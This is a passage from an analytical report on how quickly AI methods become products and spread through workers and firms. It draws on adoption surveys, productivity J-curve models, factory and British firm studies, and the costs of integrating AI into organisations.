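| Method | Published | Product | Lag | Lag on other dates | Still missing at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov models for speech | April 1975 | DragonDictate, 1990 | 15 years | 22 years, to NaturallySpeaking | Affordable computing; speech data |
| Deep networks for speech | December 2009 | Microsoft MAVIS, June 2012 | 2.5 years | 23 years, from a 1989 paper | Faster training; proof on large vocabularies |
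| AlexNet | October 2012 | Google photo search, May 2013 | 7 months | About 15 years, from 1990s convolutional networks | Suitable categories and training images |
| Attention in translation | September 2014 | Google Translate, September 2016 | 2.1 years | About a year or less, to Baidu's service | Speed; handling of rare words |
| Transformer | June 2017 | BERT in Google Search, October 2019 | 2.4 years | 4 years, to Copilot; 5.5 years, to ChatGPT | Learning from unlabelled text; scale; a chat interface |
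| Diffusion models | March 2015 | Midjourney, July 2022 | 7.3 years | 2.1 years, from the 2020 method | Image quality; speed; control by text |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | January 2022 | OpenAI o1, September 2024 | 2.6 years | None, for the prompt itself | Training for reliable steps; computing for each answer |

For the six cases since 2009, the main lags average 2.9 years. Measuring the lag for diffusion models from 2020 instead of 2015 lowers the average to about 2 years. The median falls only from about 2.5 years to 2.3, so it is the safer summary of so few cases.

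The lag for diffusion models can be measured from 2015 or 2020, depending on the purpose. By 2020 the method could compete with its rivals, so the two years that followed show how long companies and researchers took to turn a competitive method into a product. Counting from 2015 gives seven years, which shows how long an important idea can go unnoticed. Nobody in 2015 could have forecast a product within two years of the method becoming competitive, because nothing in the results suggested that it would later succeed.

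Nearly every lag is longer when measured from earlier work. *An Introduction to the Application of the Theory of Probabilistic Functions* notes that the mathematics of hidden Markov models appeared several years before Baker applied it to speech. Brooks counts twenty years from workable convolutional networks that could learn from examples to AlexNet. He estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid demonstration. Most of that time falls before the starting dates in the table, so his estimate and a product lag of two years can both be right.

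Even the publication date of a single paper can be ambiguous. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, uses a median of about 180 days between a paper's submission and its publication. The median is 97 days for work on scientific reasoning and 231 for education. A half-year difference is small compared with Dragon's 22-year lag, but it is most of AlexNet's.

A company's own paper is an especially poor starting point for measuring the lag. Google put neural speech recognition on phones before it presented its research at a conference. Wu and colleagues submitted their translation paper one day before Google announced the product, and GitHub previewed Copilot about a week before OpenAI posted its paper on the underlying model. The lags measured from these papers are about zero or negative because the companies had used the methods internally before describing them.

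The lag also seems to depend on the kind of product. Neural speech recognition, neural translation and BERT each improved a service that already had users, photo search was a new feature for people who already stored their pictures with Google, and o1 reached the public through ChatGPT. All five took less than three years. Dictation software, chatbots and image generators had to become new kinds of product, and they took five years or more on the longer dates. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a better component can go into a service that already has users and computers, whereas a new kind of product also needs an interface, a price and some idea of what people will do with it.

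### Failures and unfinished cases

Every method in the table succeeded, but most new methods never lead to a product. For example, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published capsule networks in 2017 as an alternative to convolutional networks like AlexNet, and no well-known product uses them. Such failures have no lag to include in an average. The table therefore shows only how old the methods behind famous products were when those products appeared. The chance that a method published this year will reach the public within two or three years must be far lower than the table suggests.

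A second bias makes recent lags look too short, for the same reason that recent inventions cannot yet show century-long arrival lags. Suppose researchers publish three important methods every year, and they take one, four and ten years to reach a product. The true average is always five years. Someone who measures at the end of 2026 will find the following:

| Year of publication | Lags completed by the end of 2026 | Average of completed lags |
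|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1, 4 and 10 years | 5.0 years |
| 2020 | 1 and 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 1 year | 1.0 year |

The average lag appears to fall by 80 percent, although the underlying lags have not changed. Methods with long lags are missing from the recent years because their products do not exist yet.

One remedy is to compare the share of each year's methods that reach a product within a fixed time. In the example, a third of each year's methods do so within two years, so the apparent acceleration disappears. Another remedy is to include methods that have not yet reached a product and record their lag as at least the wait so far, as medical researchers do for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Both remedies need a list of methods made before anyone knew which would succeed, but the cases above were chosen by looking back at famous products.

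The newest method in the case table dates from January 2022, so its lag could have reached at most about five years by December 2026. A method that new could not yet appear in the table if it took seven years to go from first paper to product, as diffusion did. *Innovation adoption* (2021) may have a similar problem. It tracked the spread of several algorithms through citations, found that each followed an S-curve, and concluded that the take-off stage had become shorter in recent years. A recent algorithm with a slow take-off would not yet have looked successful in 2021, so the study was unlikely to include it.

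This bias cannot explain why the lag in speech recognition fell from 15 years for hidden Markov models to two and a half for deep networks. Both methods have reached products, and the deep network method dates from 2009, so a longer lag would have had time to appear. But the comparison covers only two methods, and deep networks could go straight into recognisers that hidden Markov models had made possible. The main lags since 2009 show no clear trend.

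### Larger studies

Few researchers have measured the delay across many methods at once. One attempt covers music. Liang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does AI Innovation Go?*, classified 6,839 papers on AI and music from 2015 to April 2026 by purpose and method. They looked at three recent families of methods: transformers, diffusion models and foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. For each purpose a and method m, they defined the lag as

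lag(a, m) = year of first use for purpose a − year of first use anywhere in AI music research

and averaged it over the methods that researchers had used for that purpose.

| Purpose | Average lag, years |
|---|---|
| Generating music | 0.33 |
| Analysing and retrieving music | 2.33 |
| Copyright, ethics and governance | 3.33 |
| Education | 4.33 |
| Health | 5.00 |

Lags are counted in whole years, so music generation's average of 0.33 across three methods means that it adopted two in the year they entered the field and the third a year later. Liang and colleagues suggest that generation moves quickly because it has large datasets and standard tests, while work in education and health needs specialist knowledge and evidence from real use.

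These are lags between research papers, so they do not show when a teacher or therapist could use the methods. They also exclude methods that had not yet been applied. No paper in the sample used diffusion models for music and health, so the average of 5.00 years covers only the other two methods.

Differences in field size probably explain part of the gap. The sample has 1,522 papers on generation and only 114 on health, or about 135 a year against 10. If one paper in a hundred in each field used a new method, the first would appear after about nine months in generation and about ten years in health. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a few early papers can shift their dates. Comparing the share of papers that use a method some years after it appears would be fairer to small fields.

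Automated comparisons of papers and patents can produce worse errors. In *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, Bin Ramli (2026) sorted 30,000 documents into eight AI topics and compared when papers and patents peaked. Patents peaked first in every topic, by two and a half to eight years. The sample is a more likely cause than companies patenting methods years before researchers published them. Its patents end in 2025, while its papers run into 2026, when recent indexing changes inflated the paper count.

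Two studies of scientific research have broader samples, though they measure researchers' use of AI rather than the arrival of products. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) used a language model to identify the methods that researchers reported in their abstracts. In one broad scientific domain, AI methods appeared in about 1 percent of these abstracts by the 1990s, rose sharply from around 2015, and passed 10 percent by 2024. In other domains, their use took off only around 2016. Many researchers who took up AI in those years therefore did so three or four years after AlexNet, even though they could read the paper for free and often run the software themselves.

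*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) looked only at foundation models, across half a million papers, and found much less use. By 2024, 1.1 percent of scientific publications used a foundation model without modification and another 0.3 percent adapted one. These figures are compatible with the 10 percent because that figure covers all kinds of AI and counts only works that report their methods. Most papers that discussed foundation models did not use them, so citations would greatly overstate adoption. In linguistics, where language models fit the subject directly, more than a third of papers used one.

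## How widely and how intensively AI has been used since 2022

How quickly AI has spread outside research since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 depends on whether one counts people, firms or hours of work. In the United States, which has the most frequent data, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, and about 25 percent of firms used some kind of AI in early October. But generative AI saved only about 2 percent of all work hours in early 2026.

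### Workers and their hours

The figure for workers comes from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. About 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 fill it in online for a small payment. They belong to a commercial panel, which is not a random sample. The economists therefore recruit people to match the population's age, education, income and other traits, then weight the answers to correct for remaining differences. The results agree well with official data on earnings and job tenure, which were not used to choose the sample.

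*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports the share of people who answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" That share was 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024, fell to 31 percent the next quarter, and then rose every quarter to reach 45 percent. Including use outside work, 62 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI in May 2026. These figures are probably a little low, because people may not notice AI inside other software.

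Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares three surveys of AI use at work, which disagree on the trend. Two of them, including Gallup's, found an increase, but the one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues found a decrease. The publication also reports that nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day.

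To measure depth directly, Bick and his colleagues ask people who used generative AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) reports the total time saved as a share of all work hours, counting non-users as saving nothing. Dividing that figure by the share of workers who use AI gives roughly the share of work hours the average user saves, assuming users work about as many hours as everyone else.

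| Quarter | Workers using generative AI | All work hours saved | Saving per user, as a share of the user's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 32.7% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

The hours saved by using AI rose by a third in a year, as did the share of workers using it. The saving per user stayed at about 5 percent, or two hours in a 40-hour week, so nearly all the growth came from new users. These figures rely on workers' own estimates of how much longer their work would have taken without AI, and workers did not necessarily spend the time saved producing something else.

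In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), about 3,000 US employees surveyed in December 2025 reported using generative AI at work for an average of 1.8 hours a week. That figure is time spent using AI, not time saved, and equals about 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. It is somewhat above the 0.5 to 3.5 percent that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for August 2024, but the surveys differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

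*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of how intensively workers use generative AI. The researchers showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database. Workers ticked the tasks they performed and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. Across four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, the researchers found that use was "widespread but shallow".

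In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used generative AI, but only one occupation in six passed 70 percent. Use was highest among computer and information research scientists, at 87 percent, and lowest among animal caretakers, at 5 percent. The task with the highest share was reading documents for technical information, for which 61 percent of the workers who do it used generative AI. Nobody in the sample used it for driving trucks. Software developers and chief executives are heavy users because generative AI is fairly common for several of their tasks, rather than because everybody uses it for one.

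People doing nearly the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply it to more tasks, which suggests that learning to use it takes a one-time effort. If so, people should use it more as they gain experience, yet average weekly hours of use among people who use it for work have stayed flat since November 2024. This could happen if newcomers start with light use and hold down the average while earlier users do more.

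### Firms

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends each round to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses and rotates the groups, so a given firm answers every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The results represent all US businesses with employees, most of which are small.

Two changes of wording interrupt the series. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. By that measure, use rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). On 17 November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", which also covers office work such as marketing and accounts, and the next result was 17.3 percent.

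Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which lists every result since then, puts the share at 24.6 percent for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up about seven points in eleven months. The new wording had immediately raised the reported share by a similar amount. Joining the two series would therefore make adoption appear to have grown by about 150 percent in about a year, but it grew by only about 40 percent when the question stayed the same.

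The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". It also replaced examples such as voice recognition with newer ones, including generative tools for marketing and coding. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent. Any effect was therefore small, and it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation because the results had already moved by more than a percentage point between some earlier rounds.

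Large firms use AI much more than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the spring. Willison's average of six rounds of the Bureau's data put that share at 40.7 percent by early October, compared with 21 to 24 percent in every size group below 50 employees. Use varies about as much by industry as by size. In the spring, nearly 40 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 34 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail.

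A count of firms understates how many workers are at a firm that uses AI, because large firms employ so many people. Census economists found that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the start of 2026 accounted for 32 percent of employment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Their paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), also found that some workers use AI when their firm has not adopted it, and that some firms adopt it without their workers using it for their own tasks. These findings help explain how 45 percent of workers can use AI when only a quarter of firms do.

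Payment records give a higher figure. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of businesses in data from Ramp, a corporate spending company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses, and a firm may pay for subscriptions that hardly anyone uses, but payment records also miss the use of free tools.

Firms' spending on AI is extremely unequal. The median for the top 1 percent of firms was $7,400 per employee in July alone, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The top 10 percent spent roughly $650 per employee, and the typical company less than about $12. Adoption rates count a firm spending $12 the same as one spending $7,400. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude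 that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### Why one survey gives 18 percent and another 69

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels run by central banks. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI. In the United States, 78 percent did, at a time when the Census Bureau was reporting about 18 percent.

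Much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked. The executives ticked every technology their firm was using from a list: text generation, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, image processing, robotics, autonomous vehicles or "other". A firm counted as a user if any item was ticked. Only 41 percent ticked text generation, the most popular item, so more than a quarter of all firms counted as users only because of other technologies. A list also reminds people of uses they might forget when answering a single yes-or-no question.

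The time period differs too. A firm that uses AI to make pictures for a brochure twice a year might tick an item on the list but truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it had not used AI in the past two weeks. Who responded may also matter, because 72 percent of the executives used AI themselves at work. A manager who drafts letters with ChatGPT can reasonably tick "text generation" without thinking that the business has put AI into one of its functions.

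The Bureau gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a corporation, which only partly explains why its figure for AI use is low. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the figure was only about 30 percent in February 2026.

| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms with employees, September–October 2026 | Any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
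| Ramp, in Benaich | Ramp's US business customers, September 2026 | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, November 2025–January 2026 | At least one item ticked on a list | 69% |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function of the respondent's organisation | Nearly 90% |

McKinsey's figure is the least suitable for describing ordinary firms, since more than a third of its respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census figure is the best of the four for measuring the spread of routine use, because it comes from a representative sample and covers a short, definite period. The executive survey is better for detecting any AI use at a firm.

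In *Firm Data on AI*, 28 percent of the executives surveyed did not use AI in a typical week, 41 percent used it for up to an hour, 24 percent for one to five hours and 7 percent for longer. The average was 1.5 hours. In Britain, which also had an earlier survey round, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. Among executives too, most of the growth came from new users. The share who never used AI fell from 45 to 25 percent, so average use among those who did use it rose only from about 1.6 to 1.9 hours.

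About nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The average reported productivity gain over those three years was 0.29 percent. This figure is approximate because Yotzov and colleagues counted every small effect as 2.5 percent and every large one as 7.5 percent.

The October 2026 revision of the paper uses new data from May to July 2026 and adds Canada, Mexico and South Africa. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports that 78 percent of firms now use AI and that the net effect on employment is still close to zero. Executives credit AI with 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year over the past three years and expect 0.6 points a year over the next three. Mexican and South African firms had the lowest adoption, so adoption in the original four countries probably rose by more than the nine points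 between the two averages.

Executives may overlook some effects of AI, since it is easy not to count people a firm never hired. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) used Danish payroll records to follow firms that first adopted AI in 2023. Relative to each firm's own earlier trend, employment in late 2025 was 11 percent lower at the adopters than at other firms. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than dismissing any. But firms that adopted AI so early may have been changing in other ways, and they employ too few people for the effect to show in national employment.

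### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

The case that generative AI has spread unusually fast rests on comparisons with personal computers and the internet at the same age. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. About 20 percent used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC came out in 1981, and about the same share used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. The comparison is more careful than most because Bick, Blandin and Deming modelled their questions on those the government asked about computers from 1984 to 2003.

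Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison leaves out both cost and hours of use. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, so anyone who bought one probably meant to use it a lot. Trying ChatGPT costs nothing, and someone who asks it one question a week counts as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, depending on the measure, generative AI may well have spread much more slowly than the PC. This is a conjecture, since they offer no estimate of how many hours people spent on PCs in the early 1980s.

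*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, argues that the measures in *AI as Normal Technology* are selective. It says the right comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years rather than decades. It adds that surveys of adults leave out companies' use of AI through their own software and probably miss the heaviest users. Comparing AI with other free services would remove the difference in price. It would also make the speed of AI adoption less exceptional, because much of AI's lead over the PC would then reflect how easily any online service can reach people who already have a computer or a phone.

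If adoption follows a logistic curve and everyone eventually adopts, the rise in workers' use from 33 to 45 percent in 21 months implies a growth rate k of about 0.29 a year. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 15 years. The Census figures under the November 2025 wording imply a k of about 0.5 and a climb of just under nine years. Electric motors in American factories took roughly 30 years to make the same climb, but those figures measure the share of power that motors supplied. That is closer to a measure of how intensively factories used motors than to a count of factories with at least one.

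The adoption lag also depends on the choice of survey. If broad deployment means use by half of all firms, American firms passed that point within about three years of ChatGPT's launch according to the executive survey, although its list includes much older kinds of AI. On the Census measure, firms would get there around the end of 2028 if growth continued at the same rate, a lag of about six years. Neither figure indicates when those firms will use AI for a large part of their work.

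Even regular users can be slow to adopt a better version of a product they already have. In his conversation with O'Reilly, Narayanan cited figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on how many ChatGPT users chose reasoning models. About a year after the first of these models, o1, came out, fewer than 1 percent of free users and fewer than 7 percent of paying users chose one on a given day. Narayanan takes this as proof that habits and skills limit diffusion more than capability does.

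In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to reasoning automatically when a question needed it. Within days, Altman reported that the share of users who used reasoning each day had risen to 7 percent among free users and 24 percent among paying ones. Those users had not learned a new skill or changed how they worked. Much of the delay had come from a menu that asked people to choose between models with obscure names, and a change to the product removed that obstacle. Such changes speed adoption when the better model fits into a habit people already have, but they would help much less when a firm has to redesign a job.

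Hours of use are also becoming a less reliable measure of how deeply people use AI. They suited chatbots, which help only while somebody is typing. But a programmer who spends ten minutes giving an AI agent a task that would once have taken a day adds only ten minutes to the total, even though the agent may have done most of that day's work. Hours saved would in principle capture the difference, but the top answer in the survey by Bick and his colleagues is "more than 4" hours a week, which groups someone who saves five hours with someone who saves thirty.

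## Why organisations take years to put AI to work

A programmer can hand a task to an AI agent in ten minutes, but integrating AI into the rest of a company's work takes longer. The company has to connect a model to its data and software, decide who checks the output, and change the procedures around it. This integration makes up much of the complementary investment that AI needs.

### From a faster task to a faster process

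AI's gains shrink at each step from a task to a job, a team and an organisation, according to *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, The Productivity Institute's summary of research that a technology company commissioned. Customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more queries an hour, and professionals finished writing and analysis tasks 40 percent faster. Developers with AI coding tools produced more than three times as much code but released only 30 percent more software, because people still had to check, test and launch it.

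The arithmetic is the same for any process with several steps. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code takes 35 percent of the time needed to release software, tripling coding speed makes the whole release process 1.3 times as fast, which matches the 30 percent. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.5 times as fast. The match is only suggestive, because more code also means more to check.

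A hypothetical wholesaler wants AI to handle its suppliers' invoices. Each invoice takes staff 20 minutes on average: 5 to enter the details, 5 to match them with the order and the delivery record, 8 to sort out discrepancies and 2 to approve payment. In a successful trial, a model enters the details and staff spend 2 minutes checking them, which saves 3 of the 20 minutes.

To do the matching as well, the model needs the order and delivery records. The orders are in a twenty-year-old program that lists the same supplier under three names, and the warehouse records some deliveries on paper. Cleaning this up takes months and saves nothing in the meantime. Then the model starts to flag invoices that an experienced clerk would have passed. For example, one supplier often sends a few boxes short and makes up the difference the next month, under an arrangement that nobody wrote down.

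The large saving comes when the firm stops checking every invoice. The model pays those that match, and staff handle the rest and check a small sample of the payments. If 70 percent match and each of the others takes 12 minutes, the average time per invoice falls to 3.6 minutes, or about 4 with the sampling, a saving of 80 percent. But the warehouse has to record deliveries the same day, buyers have to stop changing orders by telephone, and the finance director has to accept that the model will sometimes pay a wrong bill. The warehouse and the buyers may well resist doing extra work to save the accounts department time. The Productivity Institute reports that only one organisation in four has changed how it works to make the most of AI.

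### The productivity J-curve

While the wholesaler's staff clean up its records, they process fewer invoices, and the accounts show their wages but no gain from the work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models what happens to productivity statistics when many firms do this at once. Such complementary investments create assets that accountants and statisticians mostly don't record.

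Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and prepare the firm for AI instead. In the third year, all 100 work in production and make 112 units with the new processes.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers preparing | Units produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting hidden assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
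| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 112 | 1.12 | 1.07 |

The last column values the preparation at its cost, 10 units a year. In year 3 it subtracts 5 units for the use of those assets, roughly what the firm would pay to rent them. Official statistics would show productivity falling 10 percent and then rising 24 percent, when it actually stayed level and then rose 7 percent.

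For a whole economy, Syverson (2022), in slides also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, gives a short formula for productivity growth:

true growth = (1 − η) × measured growth + η × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

Here η is the share of all output, including hidden assets, that consists of new hidden assets. The formula assumes that the stock of hidden assets grows as fast as ordinary capital. Suppose η is 10 percent throughout. If hidden investment grows by 20 percent a year early on and capital by 5 percent, measured productivity growth of 1 percent means true growth of 2.4 percent. If hidden investment later grows by only 2 percent and capital by 8 percent, measured growth of 3 percent means true growth of 2.1 percent.

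The error depends on growth rates, so heavy investment alone does not produce a J-curve. Corporate research and development creates large hidden assets, but Syverson finds that it causes almost no distortion because firms have invested in it at a stable rate for decades. The distortion is larger for computers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that counting the hidden assets that go with hardware and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official level.

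They infer the value of those assets from share prices. Earlier research found that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about twelve dollars of a company's market value, and they attribute most of the difference to skills and procedures. Relying on share prices is the weakest part of the method, because they also reflect market power and investors' optimism. The twelve-dollar figure has a standard error of four dollars, and Syverson also tries multiples as low as two.

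The J-curve is also easy to use as an excuse. Measured productivity would be low both in a firm that is building valuable assets and in one that is wasting its money, and outsiders may be unable to tell which is which until the gains arrive. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of its J-curve, on the grounds that firms adopted the tools before they had good ways to specify and verify the code. That is a plausible account of what is missing, but calling this point the bottom is a forecast that productivity will rise. Hidden assets don't explain every disappointment. Syverson found that correcting for them makes the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004 look slightly worse.

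### Evidence from American factories and British firms

American manufacturers that adopted AI seem to have suffered a real early dip in productivity, whereas the dip in the J-curve model is a measurement error. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021 with data on firms' performance. It studied industrial AI from before ChatGPT, such as machine vision for inspecting products. Among plants with similar size, industry, equipment and management, those one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.33 percent less productive.

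This comparison may make AI look better than it is, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt it. McElheran and colleagues therefore used a survey question about barriers to AI. Plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise used less AI. If that answer is linked to productivity only through AI use, it works a little like a coin toss that pushes some plants to adopt AI. The estimated productivity loss using this method was about 44 percent.

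A loss this large applies only to plants where expertise tipped the decision, about 3 percent of the sample, and these were much less likely than average to be highly digitised. The estimate would also be wrong if managers who overrate their plant's expertise also run other projects badly. A third method, which followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, gave a loss of about 2 percent. The evidence for an early loss is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of loss.

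AI also disrupted production, leading plants to hold more half-finished goods, use more industrial robots and cut staff. Firms that used AI by 2017 and survived to 2021 then grew faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. That fits the rising part of a J-curve, but the comparison leaves out firms that closed, so it probably overstates the recovery.

Plants at least 25 years old did worst. After adopting AI, they dropped some of their structured management practices, especially reviewing performance figures with frontline workers and making sure workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this accounts for roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants. Dropping these routines probably hurt because they had let managers draw on what experienced workers knew.

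When asked what kept them from using AI, 43 percent of plant managers named cost and 28 percent named difficulty finding a use for it. Only about 1 percent named uncertainty about regulation or industry standards. A plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that organisational readiness is a key barrier.

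Among British firms that considered AI applicable to their business, better-managed firms were more likely to use it in 2023. In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,292 such firms. They used a 2020 government survey to give each firm a management score between 0 and 1, based on how it solved problems, tracked performance, set targets and treated its staff. The score did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and its link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as its link with AI.

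The effect is modest. A firm one standard deviation above the average was about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI, in a sample where roughly a third of firms used it. Even with firm size, industry, age and region included, the statistical model explains only about 2 percent of the variation in AI use. Tracking performance and setting targets mattered most, perhaps because a firm that already measures a process can tell whether AI improves it. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were about 6 percentage points more likely to use AI than those where headquarters decided. This may be because people close to the work are better at spotting where AI would help.

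Management may seem to matter more for adopting AI than for adopting cloud computing or specialised software partly because AI was new. Most of the firms surveyed already had the other two, so there was less variation in adoption that management could explain. Half the firms said that AI did not apply to their business. Coyle and colleagues excluded those firms, although better managers might have found a use for AI.

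Close performance tracking was associated with AI use both in Britain and in American factories, but older American plants dropped this and other practices after adopting AI. A badly planned installation can therefore damage the routines a firm needs to profit from AI.

### The cost of the last mile

Plant managers named cost as a barrier more often than any other, and whether a system is worth its cost depends heavily on how many people do the same task. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates what firms would have to pay to adapt a general computer-vision model to one task at the accuracy it requires. Its example is a bakery with five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year. Checking food quality takes about 6 percent of their time, worth $2,880 per baker, so a system that did all of it would save about $14,000 a year. If adapting and running the system cost $100,000 a year, a bakery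 would need 35 bakers to break even, a threshold Brookings calls the minimum viable scale.

Across the US economy, the tasks worth automating with computer vision accounted for only 23 percent of the pay for tasks it could do. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, the economy-wide share would rise to as much as 88 percent.

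General models have since moved in that direction. Adapting a vision model used to mean collecting and labelling pictures and training the model on them. A current model that accepts pictures and text can often work from written instructions and a few examples, and its developer spreads the cost of building it over customers in every industry. MIT Sloan (2026) describes a healthcare organisation with 141 AI solutions in use and many more in development, which would be hard to justify if each one needed its own expensive model. Even there, success depended more on the continued involvement of people who knew the work than on the technology. Coyle and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that ready-made AI tools still need a lot of development and customisation inside the firm.

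Cheaper models can't solve all of the bakery's problem either. Each baker spends about half an hour a day on checks, probably a few minutes at a time, and still has to be there for the rest of the work. The bakery saves $14,000 only if it can fill those minutes with other useful work or pay for fewer hours. The technical work of deploying AI has probably become much cheaper, but a firm still has to rearrange jobs before it saves money.

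### Can AI install itself?

Two large software rewrites in 2026 suggest that AI can already do a good deal of the technical work of integration. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Anthropic's model Claude rewrote the original's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which would make the rewrite roughly three to seven times as fast.

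Firms often keep old software because replacing it is expensive and risky, so cheap rewrites remove one cause of delay. The wholesaler could perhaps replace its twenty-year-old order program in weeks. But a rewrite has two advantages that most integration lacks. Engineers can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Users can also carry on as before, so few people have to agree to the change. The wholesaler's future invoice process has no working version to test against, and it requires several departments to change their habits.

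AI can also help to uncover unwritten knowledge, for example by reading years of emails or interviewing clerks about the supplier with the missing boxes. *Beyond Implementation*, by Treacy, Looney and colleagues, studied such AI-assisted documentation at a global technology company, using a survey of 75 people and focus groups with 23. Whether people kept using the system depended as much on the company's culture and their own engagement as on the system itself. This is a small study of one firm, but the result is plausible, because a clerk who suspects that a description of her work will be used to replace her has little reason to give a complete one.

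How much time AI can save on a project depends on how much of the project is technical work. Suppose an integration takes 36 months and AI makes the technical work five times as fast. If technical work took up 30 of those months, the project would now take 12. If it took up only 12, and people spent the other 24 agreeing on new roles and learning them, the project would still take more than 26. The history of computers suggests that the slower case is more likely, although AI could do part of the reorganisation that held firms back then.

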